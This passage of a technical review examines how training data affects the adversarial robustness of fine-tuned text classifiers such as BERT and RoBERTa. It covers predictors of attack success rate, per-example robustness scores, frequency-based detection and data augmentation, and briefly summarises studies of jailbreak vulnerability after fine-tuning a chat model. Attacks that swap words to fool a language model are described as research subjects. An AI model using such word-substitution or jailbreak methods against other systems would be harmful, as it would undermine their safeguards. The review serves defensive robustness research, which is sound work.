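- Banking77, with bank customers' queries in 77 categories
- a TweetEval set, with tweets labelled by emoji

They first set aside 100 test texts from each corpus. For each example, they picked a corpus at random and drew 900 training texts and 100 validation texts that did not overlap with its test set. They fine-tuned BERT on the 900 texts, attacked it on the corpus's test set with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug and PWWS (another method that swaps words), and averaged the four ASRs. They did the same with RoBERTa and ran additional experiments with ELECTRA, GPT-2 and BART.

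Banking77 and the emoji set have far more labels than the other corpora, so the researchers merged their labels into 2, 4, 5, 10 or 14 classes, choosing the number at random each time. They grouped labels by their position in the list. To get four classes from the emoji set, for example, they combined consecutive labels in groups of about five and discarded the texts with leftover labels. Texts in the same class may therefore have little in common.

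Dang and colleagues compared linear regression, random forests and gradient boosting. Linear regression predicts ASR from a weighted sum of the features. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training sets by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the texts average more than 50 tokens, and predicts the mean ASR of the sets that end up in the same branch. Gradient boosting also uses trees, but adds them one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors.

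### The 13 features

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Embedding distribution | mean distance between classes, Fisher's discriminant ratio, Calinski-Harabasz index, Davies-Bouldin index, number of clusters |
| Label distribution | number of classes, skewness, kurtosis |
| Learnability for a small model | misclassification rate |
| Token statistics | average, minimum and maximum number of tokens per text, number of unique tokens |

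The features in the first group do not depend on BERT, because the embeddings come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which represents each text by 512 numbers. The number of clusters and the Davies-Bouldin index are also computed without the labels. A clustering algorithm groups texts whose embeddings are close together, and the index compares the spread of these clusters with the distances between them. A lower value means tighter, more distinct clusters.

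Skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of the label distribution, but they treat label numbers as quantities. Renumbering the topics of AG News could change both without changing the texts. In a perfectly balanced dataset with consecutively numbered labels, skewness is 0, and kurtosis rises from 1 with two labels to 1.79 with 14. In such datasets, these two features provide no information beyond the number of classes.

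The misclassification rate is the share of texts that a small character-level network gets wrong. A high rate may mean that the task is difficult or the labels are inconsistent.

The number of unique tokens measures how varied the vocabulary is. Its formula counts a token if it "exists once", which could mean that it counts every distinct token or only tokens that occur exactly once. Dang and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of diverse training texts.

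### Class separation on four points

Fisher's ratio and the Calinski-Harabasz index both compare the distances between classes with the spread within them. Let N be the number of texts, K the number of classes and N_k the number of texts in class k. Let m_k be the mean embedding of class k and m the mean of all embeddings. The spread within classes is

S_W = Σ_k Σ_{x in class k} ‖x − m_k‖²

and the spread between classes is

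S_B = Σ_k N_k ‖m_k − m‖²

Fisher's ratio (FR) and the standard Calinski-Harabasz index (CHI) are then

FR = S_B / S_W

CHI = (S_B / S_W) × (N − K)/(K − 1)

Higher values of both mean better-separated classes. Suppose one class consists of the points (0, −1) and (0, 1), and the other of (4, −1) and (4, 1). The class means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the overall mean is (2, 0). Each point lies at distance 1 from its class mean, so S_W = 4. Each class mean lies at distance 2 from the overall mean, so S_B = 2 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 16. Fisher's ratio is 16/4 = 4, and the index is 4 × 2/1 = 8. Moving the second class two units closer to the first reduces both:

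| Distance between class means | S_B | S_W | Fisher's ratio | Standard index | Index as printed in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last column differs because the formula in Dang and colleagues' appendix is inverted, with S_W / S_B instead of S_B / S_W. Their verbal description matches the standard index, for which a higher score is better, but a higher score under the printed formula means the classes are less separated.

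The difference affects how to read their main finding, which links robustness to a low Fisher's ratio and a high Calinski-Harabasz index. For a fixed number of texts and classes, the standard index always rises and falls with Fisher's ratio, so robustness could not be linked to a low value of one and a high value of the other. The printed version moves in the opposite direction to Fisher's ratio, which suggests that the researchers used the printed formula.

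The standard index could still produce the same pattern across datasets with different numbers of classes. With 900 texts, the factor (N − K)/(K − 1) is 898 for two classes but only 68 for 14. A two-class dataset with a Fisher's ratio of 0.05 would have an index of 45, while a 14-class dataset with a ratio of 0.5 would have an index of only 34. Fisher's ratio has no such ambiguity, so it is the safer guide to the direction of the finding.

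### How accurate the predictions are

Dang and colleagues evaluated the predictors in two ways. For "interpolation", they repeatedly split the 500 examples at random, training on 80% and testing on 20%, so the test examples came from corpora that also appeared in training. For "extrapolation", they split by corpus, using five corpora for training, two for validation and two for testing.

The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points of ASR. If the true ASR is 50% and the prediction is 46%, the error is 4 points.

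| Classifier | Forest, seen corpora | Forest, unseen | Boosting, seen | Boosting, unseen | Linear, seen | Linear, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| RoBERTa | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 17.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| ELECTRA | 4.7 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| BART | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

These errors are small compared with the variation in ASR across the training sets. The reported error statistics for BERT and RoBERTa imply a standard deviation of roughly 18 points. For BERT, the forest explained about 90% of the variance on seen corpora and 89% on unseen ones.

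Gradient boosting was nearly as accurate as the random forest on seen corpora for BERT and RoBERTa, but did poorly on unseen ones, where it explained only 39% and 14% of the variance. It seems to have fitted details of the training corpora that did not carry over to others. The study's introduction gives an error range of 0.025 to 0.176 for the random forest, but the 0.176 is gradient boosting's error.

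Linear regression predicted the ASR of BERT and RoBERTa on unseen corpora about as well as the forest, so a weighted sum of the features captures most of the relationship for those two models. It was less reliable for ELECTRA and GPT-2, where its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was about 15 points for both, compared with 7 to 8 for the forest.

In another test, Dang and colleagues trained the forest on results from three classifiers and used it to predict the ASR of a fourth. The average error was 4.5 points for BERT, 7.5 for DistilBERT, 5.2 for RoBERTa and 4.9 for DistilRoBERTa. Datasets that made one classifier vulnerable therefore tended to make the others vulnerable too, which favours a data-centric explanation. But the test is fairly easy, because DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa are smaller models trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa, so the training results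 always included a model closely related to the one left out.

The forest was less accurate for datasets with more than ten classes. Dang and colleagues suggest that adding classes makes a classifier more vulnerable until the effect levels off.

### The 30- to 193-fold speed-up

The attacks take up most of the time in a conventional evaluation. In one example, fine-tuning took 131 seconds and the four attacks took 4,677 seconds, a total of 4,808. The predictor took 153 seconds, almost all of it spent computing the features, so it was about 31 times faster. Dang and colleagues report speed-ups of 30 to 193 times.

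These figures exclude the time needed to build the predictor. Collecting the 500 examples took 72 hours, as long as about 54 conventional evaluations at 4,808 seconds each. That is surprisingly short, at only 518 seconds per example. Either many evaluations ran in parallel or a typical evaluation takes much less time than the one used as an illustration. If the latter is true, the typical speed-up would be much smaller.

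All the time saved comes from skipping the attacks, since computing the features took longer than fine-tuning BERT. A quick test of the fine-tuned classifier could therefore be a strong alternative. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, studied such tests for jailbreaks, attacks that get a chat model to comply with a harmful request. Submitting a request unchanged took about one second, compared with 1,731 seconds for a set of six attacks. The two methods ranked models from several families in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.94). Dang and colleagues acknowledge that signals from the fine-tuned model could improve their predictions, but they left them out to separate the effects of the data from those of the model.

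They also applied the forest to fine-tuning sets that included adversarial examples, as in adversarial training. It consistently predicted a lower ASR for these sets, although it had not been trained on any like them. They take this as evidence that the features capture the benefit of adversarial training, but they do not compare the size of the predicted drop with a measured one. Morris and colleagues had found no significant gain from this kind of training, so the lower predictions may not be correct.

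The predicted ASR could fall even if the added texts did not improve robustness, because synonyms and misspellings introduce new tokens and the forest associates more unique tokens with a lower ASR. Adding random misspellings to the training set would be a useful control. If the predicted ASR fell just as much and the measured ASR did not, the forest would be responding to vocabulary alone.

### Why better-separated classes went with more vulnerable models

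Dang and colleagues tested which features mattered by shuffling the values of one feature at a time and measuring how much the predictions worsened. They also increased a feature in small steps and traced how the predicted ASR changed. Features of the embedding distribution and the token statistics had the most influence, and four features showed a clear relationship with ASR. Greater robustness was associated with more unique tokens, fewer classes, a lower Fisher's ratio and a higher Calinski-Harabasz index. The last two results mean that models were more vulnerable when the classes were better separated.

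The importance scores cannot show which measure of separation matters. Because every training set has 900 texts, Fisher's ratio and the number of classes determine the Calinski-Harabasz index exactly, so shuffling one of the three leaves much of its information in the other two.

The direction of the finding is surprising because an attacker should have to change a text more to move it into a distant class. Concentration theory supports this expectation, since Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies a small region far from the others. In their survey, Xiong and colleagues report that robustness tends to be greater when classes are dense and far apart. They add that splitting a broad class such as "animal" into "cat" and "dog" may also help, whereas Dang and colleagues found that more classes went with less robustness. However, the survey draws mostly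 on images, and Xiong and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to measure separation in real datasets.

Dang and colleagues say that having more classes makes the model less robust because the classes overlap more. This seems to conflict with their other result, which associates a low Fisher's ratio with greater robustness, because overlapping classes have a low Fisher's ratio.

The two correlations may reflect a single relationship. Splitting a class into smaller ones cannot increase the spread within classes, and the total spread of the texts stays the same. Fisher's ratio therefore rises or stays the same when the same texts get finer labels. A dataset with more classes may have a higher ratio for this reason alone. More classes may also make an attack easier because it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, and a 14-class task has 13 wrong labels for each text.

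The researchers' comparison with concentration theory adds to the confusion. They cite work by Si and colleagues (2021) in which adding texts made the embeddings denser and the classifier more robust. They describe their own finding as complementary, even though they found that "sparser input embeddings lead to greater model robustness". On their conference poster, they state the reverse, that models trained on denser embeddings are more robust.

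Fisher's ratio falls when the class means move closer together, which makes the embeddings denser overall, but also when the texts within each class spread out, which makes them sparser. Doubling every distance leaves it unchanged. Because the ratio measures relative separation and doesn't measure density, the finding neither confirms nor refutes a theory about concentration. That theory also concerns whether a robust classifier exists, while the study measured the classifiers that ordinary fine-tuning produced.

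Clearly separated classes may encourage a classifier to rely on a few words, which could explain the finding. In a news corpus, "striker" or "shares" may be enough to identify the topic, so an attack would have to replace only those words. If no single word determines the label, the classifier may have to combine many clues, which would be harder to remove. Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

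Alternatively, classifiers trained on poorly separated data may have learned less and only look more robust, as may be true of GPT-2 in the comparison by Neerudu and colleagues. At the extreme, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an ASR of 0%. Fine-tuning on only 900 texts could leave some classifiers partway to this extreme, especially when the labels merge classes arbitrarily.

Dang and colleagues write that five passes through the training data were enough for good results on the test set, but they report no clean accuracies that would let readers check this. Their feature analysis is some evidence against this explanation. The small network's misclassification rate should reflect how hard a task is, yet it was not among the most influential features. But they point out that this network relies on local patterns, so its errors can vary widely while the transformer's robustness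 stays much the same.

### Nine corpora behind 500 examples

The 500 training sets come from nine corpora. Sets from the same corpus share a topic, a style and a typical text length, so they are far from independent, and a correlation between a feature and ASR depends mostly on differences between the corpora. A correlation of 0.09 would be statistically significant at the 5% level with 500 independent cases, but it would have to reach 0.67 with nine.

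This especially weakens the results on seen corpora. A random split leaves about 44 training sets from each corpus among the predictor's 400 training examples. The predictor could learn to identify a corpus from its text length and vocabulary, then output that corpus's typical ASR. It would be accurate without having learned anything about why some datasets produce more robust classifiers. For the two corpora with merged labels, it could also use the number of classes.

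A baseline that always predicts the corpus's average ASR would show how much of the accuracy comes from identifying the corpus. Dang and colleagues do not report this baseline. The performance of gradient boosting collapses on unseen corpora, as one would expect if it had mainly learned to tell corpora apart.

The shared test sets make the task easier still. Dang and colleagues assume that a different test set from the same corpus would give nearly the same ASR. But with 100 texts and an ASR of 50%, the standard error for a single attack is 5 points. Averaging four attacks reduces this, though probably not by half, because a text vulnerable to one attack is likely to be vulnerable to others. The errors of 3.7 and 2.5 points on seen corpora therefore apply to one set of test texts per corpus, and predictions for a new test set would probably be less accurate.

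The results on unseen corpora are much stronger evidence, because the predictor cannot have memorised their ASR. With thirteen features, linear regression can fit the average ASRs of five training corpora perfectly even if the features are meaningless, but such a fit would fail on new corpora. An error of about 4 points on the unseen corpora suggests that the features contain general information about robustness.

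However, some of the unseen corpora were not entirely new, because the Polarity and Full versions of the Amazon reviews come from the same source, as do the two Yelp versions. If the researchers divided the corpora at random, the five training corpora would have included a held-out version's counterpart 62.5% of the time and at least one other review corpus 98% of the time. A stricter test would hold out all Amazon and Yelp reviews together and report the error for each unseen corpus separately.

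The overlap could also be useful, because comparing the two versions of the Yelp reviews would show how the number of classes affects ASR while the kind of text stays roughly constant. Banking77 allows a similar comparison across five class counts, although the arbitrary mergers of classes would complicate it.

### Whether editing the data would change robustness

Dang and colleagues suggest that the predictor could help engineers select or remove training texts to make a model more robust. That would work only if the features cause robustness or reliably vary with something that does.

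To address confounding, they hold the architecture fixed and vary only the training data, whereas earlier studies, they argue, mixed the effects of the two. They also consider whether someone could have poisoned the data, which might affect both the features and the robustness, but they assume this did not happen because they used official published datasets. They accept that they may have overlooked other confounders and hope for causal studies.

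Holding the architecture fixed rules it out as the cause of differences in robustness, but topic, text length and the test texts could still explain them, because all three change with the corpus. For instance, long reviews contain many unique tokens, but they also give an attacker more words to replace.

The relationship could even reverse within a corpus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that topic corpora have a Fisher's ratio of about 0.5 and an ASR of about 60%, while review corpora have a ratio of about 0.05 and an ASR of about 40%. Across the corpora, better separation goes with greater vulnerability. Increasing the separation within either kind of corpus could still lower its ASR, as the theory suggests. An engineer who reduced the separation in a dataset because of the correlation across corpora would then make the classifier less robust.

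About 55 of the existing 500 examples come from each corpus and share a test set, so one could start by calculating the correlation between Fisher's ratio and ASR separately for each corpus. Dang and colleagues do not report these correlations. Random samples from one corpus probably differ too little in separation to show a clear effect, so a better experiment would train one classifier on 900 texts chosen to be well separated and another on 900 chosen to overlap, with the same number of classes and average length, and attack both on the same test set.

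Other experiments have changed text training sets directly, with mixed results. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) compares augmentations that preserve a text's label with ones that change it in a known way, such as blending two texts and their labels. With ten original examples per class, the augmentations that changed labels improved robustness to three attacks by 4% on average, while those that preserved labels reduced it by 1%. Augmentation helped with topic classification. For sentiment, it raised accuracy on clean text by 5% on average but did not make the models more robust, and accuracy had a weak negative correlation with robustness (−0.28). One possible explanation is that some classifiers appear robust because they have learned less, but the study does not establish the cause.

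Robustness can also depend on what a model was trained on before its final training set. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* compares BERT classifiers fine-tuned on the same final dataset after different earlier training. Under A2T, a word-swapping attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was 25.4% with no earlier fine-tuning, 19.0% after fine-tuning on one other dataset and 33.0% after fine-tuning on another. All 13 features of the final dataset were the same in the three cases, so the predictor would have given the same forecast for each. With a different final dataset, however, earlier training changed the ASR by less than 1%.

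The features cannot show the effect of dataset size either, because every training set contained 900 texts. Dataset size appears to have a modest effect on the robustness of image models. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that ten times as much data reduced ASR by about 3.2% on average.

Predictions also apply only to attacks like those in the study. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that training text-scoring models against word swaps often did little to improve their robustness to inserted content and sometimes reduced it. A classifier may therefore be vulnerable to other attacks even if its training set is associated with a low average ASR under four attacks that alter words or characters.

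### A similar study on a chat model

No direct replication of the 13-feature study on new corpora appears to have been published by October 2026. In the closest later work, *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, on six question-and-answer datasets. They also computed 13 features per dataset, including length, readability, sentiment, toxicity and the similarity between prompts and answers. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak succeeds, so it measures failures of safety training rather than classification errors.

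The average attack success rate under three attacks was 18.8% before fine-tuning. It rose only to between 20.0% and 21.7% after fine-tuning on general instructions or on engineering, legal or cybersecurity texts. After fine-tuning on two sets of harmful requests and answers, it rose to 42.5% and 61.7%.

Longer answers and more toxic prompts each correlated with a higher ASR (rank correlation of about 0.71). A higher type-token ratio in the answers, the number of distinct tokens divided by the total, correlated with a lower ASR (−0.71). This last result resembles the link between unique tokens and robustness in BERT, but the two may be largely unrelated, because the type-token ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, while the number of unique tokens tends to rise.

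Pandey and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0009 for the correlation with answer length. That value matches a calculation with 18 data points, one for each combination of six datasets and three attacks. But the features are the same for every attack, so there are only six independent cases, and with six the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.11.

The two harmful datasets also account for nearly all of the variation in ASR. Any feature that distinguishes them from the other four will correlate with ASR, whether or not it contributes to the vulnerability. Pandey and colleagues estimate how much of each feature's effect passes through changes in the model's internal representations, but six datasets are too few to separate the effect of toxicity from those of length and vocabulary. Fine-tuning on harmful answers of different lengths to the same requests would test more directly whether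 length matters.

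## What single training examples and word frequencies contribute

Zheng and colleagues gave every training text its own robustness score because statistics about a whole training set cannot show which texts make a classifier fragile. They then fine-tuned BERT on texts with high or low scores to compare their effects.

### Scoring each training text

The scoring takes place during ordinary fine-tuning. In every epoch, or pass through the training data, Zheng and colleagues perturb the word embeddings of each text with eight steps of projected gradient descent and record the resulting loss, called the adversarial loss. BERT itself learns only from the unperturbed texts. After T epochs, text i has a mean and a standard deviation:

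μ_i = (1/T) Σ_t ℓ_adv(x_i, y_i, θ_t)

σ_i = √[(1/T) Σ_t (ℓ_adv(x_i, y_i, θ_t) − μ_i)²]

Here θ_t stands for the model's parameters at the end of epoch t. The mean is the text's "sensitivity" and the standard deviation its "variability". With invented losses for three epochs, the two numbers separate three kinds of text:

| Adversarial loss in epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Type |
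|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.16 | robust |
| 2.6, 3.2, 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.49 | non-robust |
| 0.4, 2.9, 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.08 | swing |

Most texts in SST-2 are non-robust. The adversarial loss of the most robust tenth of the texts fell steadily during fine-tuning, even though BERT received no adversarial training.

Robust texts tend to express their sentiment plainly, as in "a charming, funny and beautifully crafted import". Many non-robust ones are ambiguous or incomplete, such as the fragment "is tragically". The two groups may also differ in their labels. Nine of the ten robust texts printed in the paper are positive and all ten non-robust ones are negative, but Zheng and colleagues do not report the balance of labels in the larger groups.

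### Training BERT on half of the data

For the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from scratch on half of the training set at a time and attacked each model with TextFooler. Besides SST-2, they used QQP, where the task is to recognise whether two questions are paraphrases. They also trained a model on all the data with FreeLB, the adversarial training method that perturbs embeddings.

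| Training data | SST-2, clean | SST-2, under attack | QQP, clean | QQP, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 92.1% | 6.1% | 90.1% | 20.8% |
| Most robust half | 91.1% | 23.9% | 75.5% | 28.7% |
| Half with the most swing | 91.6% | 17.2% | 88.9% | 20.6% |
| Least robust half | 93.1% | 4.7% | 86.2% | 18.3% |
| All texts, with FreeLB | 91.7% | 29.4% | 90.2% | 27.4% |

On SST-2, the choice of training texts clearly affected robustness. Two training sets of the same size, used with the same loss and network, gave accuracies under attack that differed by 19 points, and the model trained on the better set lost only 1 point of clean accuracy.

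The result on QQP is weaker. Accuracy under attack rose by 8 points, but clean accuracy fell by nearly 15. The attack success rate fell from 76.9% to 62.0%, so the attacks changed a smaller share of the model's correct answers. However, a classifier that has learned less, or that tends to predict one label, can also have a lower attack success rate. Reporting accuracy for each label would help check this.

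Zheng and colleagues conclude that training BERT on the robust half of QQP protects it better than FreeLB does, but this holds only for the FreeLB figure in the table above. In their main comparison of defences, FreeLB has an accuracy under attack of 36.4% on QQP, compared with 28.7% for data selection.

On SST-2, accuracy under attack rose from 9.9% for a model trained on the most robust 10% of texts to 11.5% with the most robust 30% and 23.9% with the most robust 50%, then fell to 6.1% with the full set. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model needs enough data to learn the task, and that it then learns fragile patterns from the remaining texts. This is plausible, but it does not explain why accuracy more than doubled between 30% and 50%.

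A text that is easy to learn is also not necessarily robust. When the researchers selected the half of the texts with a low mean and low spread of ordinary training loss, instead of adversarial loss, accuracy under attack was 12.7% on SST-2 and 14.5% on QQP. Most of the benefit of selecting by adversarial loss seems to come from its mean. On SST-2, selecting texts by a low mean alone gave 21.0% accuracy under attack, while a low spread alone gave 5.8%.

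A text's score depends on the model as well as the data. Zheng and colleagues define a text's robustness as the robustness of the model on that text, and they computed every score with BERT. A text may also score well because the training set contains many others like it, so removing those could change its score. In the notation R(f, D, D*), the experiment changes D, but f determines how D changes. Scoring the texts with BERT and then training a different model on the selected half would show how far the scores depend on BERT.

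### A different loss for the robust texts

Discarding half of the data is a wasteful way to gain robustness, so Zheng and colleagues looked for a way to keep all of it. They noticed that BERT learns the robust texts quickly. Its training loss on them approaches zero while its loss on test texts rises, a sign of overfitting. They suggest that BERT fits these texts using simple patterns before it learns their robust features.

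To slow this down, they trained BERT on all texts but altered the loss only for the robust ones, using flooding or label smoothing to keep the training loss from getting very low. Their appendix repeats the experiment with the altered loss on other parts of the data. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler attacks when the altered loss applies to half of the texts.

| Half with the altered loss | SST-2, flooding | SST-2, label smoothing | QQP, flooding | QQP, label smoothing |
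|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 6.1% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Most robust | 46.0% | 41.4% | 39.4% | 44.5% |
| Most swing | 14.6% | 26.3% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| Least robust | 11.9% | 7.1% | 27.6% | 24.2% |

Applying the altered loss to the robust half kept clean accuracy within about 1 point of ordinary training. On AG News, accuracy under attack rose from 14.7% to 76.6% with flooding and to 79.4% with label smoothing.

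These gains depend on both the data and the loss. On SST-2, flooding added 40 points when applied to the robust half but only 6 when applied to the least robust half. On QQP, it added 19 and 7 points respectively, so more than a third of the gain did not require choosing the robust texts. Flooding acts only on low losses, and BERT learns the robust texts sooner, so the robust half may have received more flooding. This difference in exposure cannot explain the label smoothing results, because label smoothing changes the target for every selected text from the start.

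The appendix varies the share of texts given the altered loss, adding the most robust first, and reports that robustness rises up to a threshold and then falls. It does not test a random half of the texts. It also states, without figures, that flooding alone does less well than the combined method. When Liu and colleagues flooded all texts, accuracy under attack on SST-2 and AG News was lower than with the combined method, but they used a different flood level and more epochs. The appendix also states that there is no evidence that label smoothing alone helps, although Wang and Lin later found mostly small gains.

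Zheng and colleagues describe no check for miscalibration, which can mislead an attack. Such a check is especially important here because they set the smoothing coefficient α to 0.8. The target for the correct label is then only 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 with two labels and 0.4 with the four labels of AG News, so BERT learns to be barely confident about the plainest texts in the training set.

When Raina and colleagues made a model underconfident, its apparent robustness to TextFooler rose by only about 3 points. An illusion of that size would leave most of the gain on SST-2 intact. But a model trained on such soft targets may behave differently from a rescaled one, so the attacks would have to be repeated with rescaled scores to determine how much of the gain is real.

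### Rare words as substitutes

Word frequency is a simpler property of the data, because counting it doesn't require training a model. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) compared how often replaced words and their substitutes occur in the fine-tuning set. They attacked RoBERTa with PWWS and a genetic algorithm, and as a baseline replaced random words with random synonyms. The table gives average natural logarithms of the frequencies, so a difference of 2.5 means the substitute is about 12 times rarer.

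| Dataset | Method | Replaced words | Substitutes | RoBERTa's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| IMDB | Genetic algorithm | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% |
| IMDB | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |
| SST-2 | Random synonyms | 5.4 | 2.1 | 87.2% |
| SST-2 | Genetic algorithm | 4.4 | 1.9 | 40.8% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 57.4% |

The substitutes were consistently rarer than the words they replaced. Part of this difference comes from words that never occur in the fine-tuning set, especially on SST-2, where excluding them reduces the difference for PWWS from 1.9 to 0.8.

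A classifier has seen few labelled examples of a rare word, so what it learns about the word may be unreliable. But rarity alone does not make a swap harmful. Random synonyms lowered word frequency the most and did by far the least damage, reducing RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB only from 93.4% to 87.3%. Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than it is, so almost any synonym swap will lower the average frequency. The attacks succeed by finding, among the many swaps that introduce rarer words, the few that the classifier handles badly.

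Mozes and colleagues used the frequency gap to build a detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). For each word in a text whose frequency is below a threshold, FGWS looks up similar words in a synonym dictionary and pre-trained word vectors. It replaces the rare word with the most frequent of these if that word is more common than the original. If the classifier's confidence in its first prediction then falls by more than a second threshold, FGWS flags the text as adversarial.

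In one example, the PWWS attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa's prediction changed from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. FGWS put the two original words back, and confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%, a large enough drop to detect the attack.

On IMDB, FGWS detected 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks and 81.5% of successful genetic attacks, while wrongly flagging 9.3% of unmodified texts. On SST-2, it detected 65.6% of the PWWS attacks and 57.0% of the genetic ones, while wrongly flagging 11.4% of unmodified texts. Classifying the rewritten texts instead of the attacked ones raised RoBERTa's accuracy under PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4% on IMDB and from 57.4% to 78.2% on SST-2. On unmodified texts, the rewriting lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2.

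Replacing only words that were missing from the fine-tuning set worked much less well than FGWS. For a convolutional network on IMDB under PWWS, it raised accuracy from 10.2% to 27.4%, while FGWS raised it to 70.2%. Words that were rare in the fine-tuning set therefore seem to matter too. But FGWS also changes more words, and Hauser and colleagues used random rewordings that ignored frequency to correct most of the errors TextFooler caused. Some of the benefit of FGWS may therefore come from making any change to the attack's carefully chosen wording.

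An attacker who knows about FGWS could choose only substitutes as common as the original words. Mozes and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this restriction made attacks much less successful, which they attribute to the smaller choice of substitutes. Removing the same number of candidates at random would show whether frequency also matters.

### Adding attacked and blended texts

If classifiers fail on wordings that are rare in their training data, adding more wordings should help, but attacked texts can cover only a tiny part of the possible rewordings. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, try to fill in the space between training texts with mixup, which blends two examples:

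x̂ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ŷ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Words cannot be averaged, so x_i and x_j are the vectors that represent the two texts in one of the upper layers of BERT. With λ = 0.7, blending a positive text with a negative one gives a target of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative". Each pair can be two original texts, two attacked texts or one of each.

The table gives accuracy under TextFooler for the version of mixup that uses one vector per text.

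| Training | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | RoBERTa, SST-2 | RoBERTa, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Attacked texts added | 9.0% | 3.1% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| Mixup only | 4.6% | 2.7% | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| Both | 17.4% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 49.2% |

The combination did better than either method alone in all four cases, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Si and colleagues attribute the gain to broader coverage of the possible attacks. Mixup also gives the model soft targets, as label smoothing does, so part of the gain could come from lower confidence. Si and colleagues report no calibration check.

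Mixup is hard to classify as data-centric or model-centric because it generates extra training examples that exist only as vectors inside a particular network. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) connects the two approaches further by mixing adapters, which are small trainable modules added to a pre-trained model, and presents data augmentation and model augmentation as linked.

Si and colleagues also found a problem with a common way of testing such defences, which is to generate adversarial texts for one model and reuse them to test every other model. To see how misleading this can be, they attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler, then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed.

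| Dataset | Attacked model, its own adversarial texts | New seed, the same texts | New seed, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.7% | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| IMDB | 3.5% | 76.6% | 1.6% |

BERT retrained with a new random seed showed no improvement against a fresh attack, although it seemed far more robust when tested on old adversarial texts. A defence tested on old adversarial texts can therefore appear to work merely because it involves retraining.

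This also changes how to interpret experiments on transfer between models. The older networks that Jin and colleagues tested correctly classified most of the adversarial IMDB texts that BERT had misclassified, but a second BERT trained on the same reviews did almost as well. Most of these errors may therefore be specific to one training run and provide little evidence about either the architecture or the data. A data-centric or model-centric account has to explain the high overall failure rate that the runs share.

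Random variation helps to explain why studies disagree about whether adding attacked texts to the training data improves robustness. Morris and colleagues found that the robustness of models trained this way varied considerably between random initialisations and even between epochs of the same run. They note that Jin and colleagues, who reported an improvement, trained only one model on each training set.

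### Texts edited to change the label

Adding reworded texts with their original labels to the training data teaches a classifier to keep its answer when words change, but it can then keep its answer even when the new words change the correct label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that robust training on synonym swaps cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36% to 11% on MNLI. The success rate of antonym attacks, which change the correct label and succeed when the model keeps its answer, rose from 56% to 63%.

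To create counterfactually augmented data, people make a small edit to a text that changes its correct label, and the model trains on both versions. For instance, a picture caption about two children eating pizza supports the statement that the children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the statement makes it contradict the caption. Since the rest of the statement stays the same, the model should learn that the edited word determines the label.

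Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that the model may learn to look only at the kinds of words that people edited. If nobody changes "two children" to "three children", numbers appear irrelevant. They also prove that, for a simple linear model, editing too few of the informative features can give a larger test error than using no edited texts.

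They tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI examples, half of them edited versions of the other half. Each training set contained one kind of edit, and the baseline used 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy on test texts with different kinds of edits.

| Training data | Single words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers or quantities changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
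| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Single words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Each kind of edit to the training examples improved accuracy on test texts edited in the same way and reduced it on texts edited in other ways. This pattern did not hold on BoolQ, where replacing single words in some of the training examples improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested, including a rise from 61.0% to 70.8% on edits to quantities.

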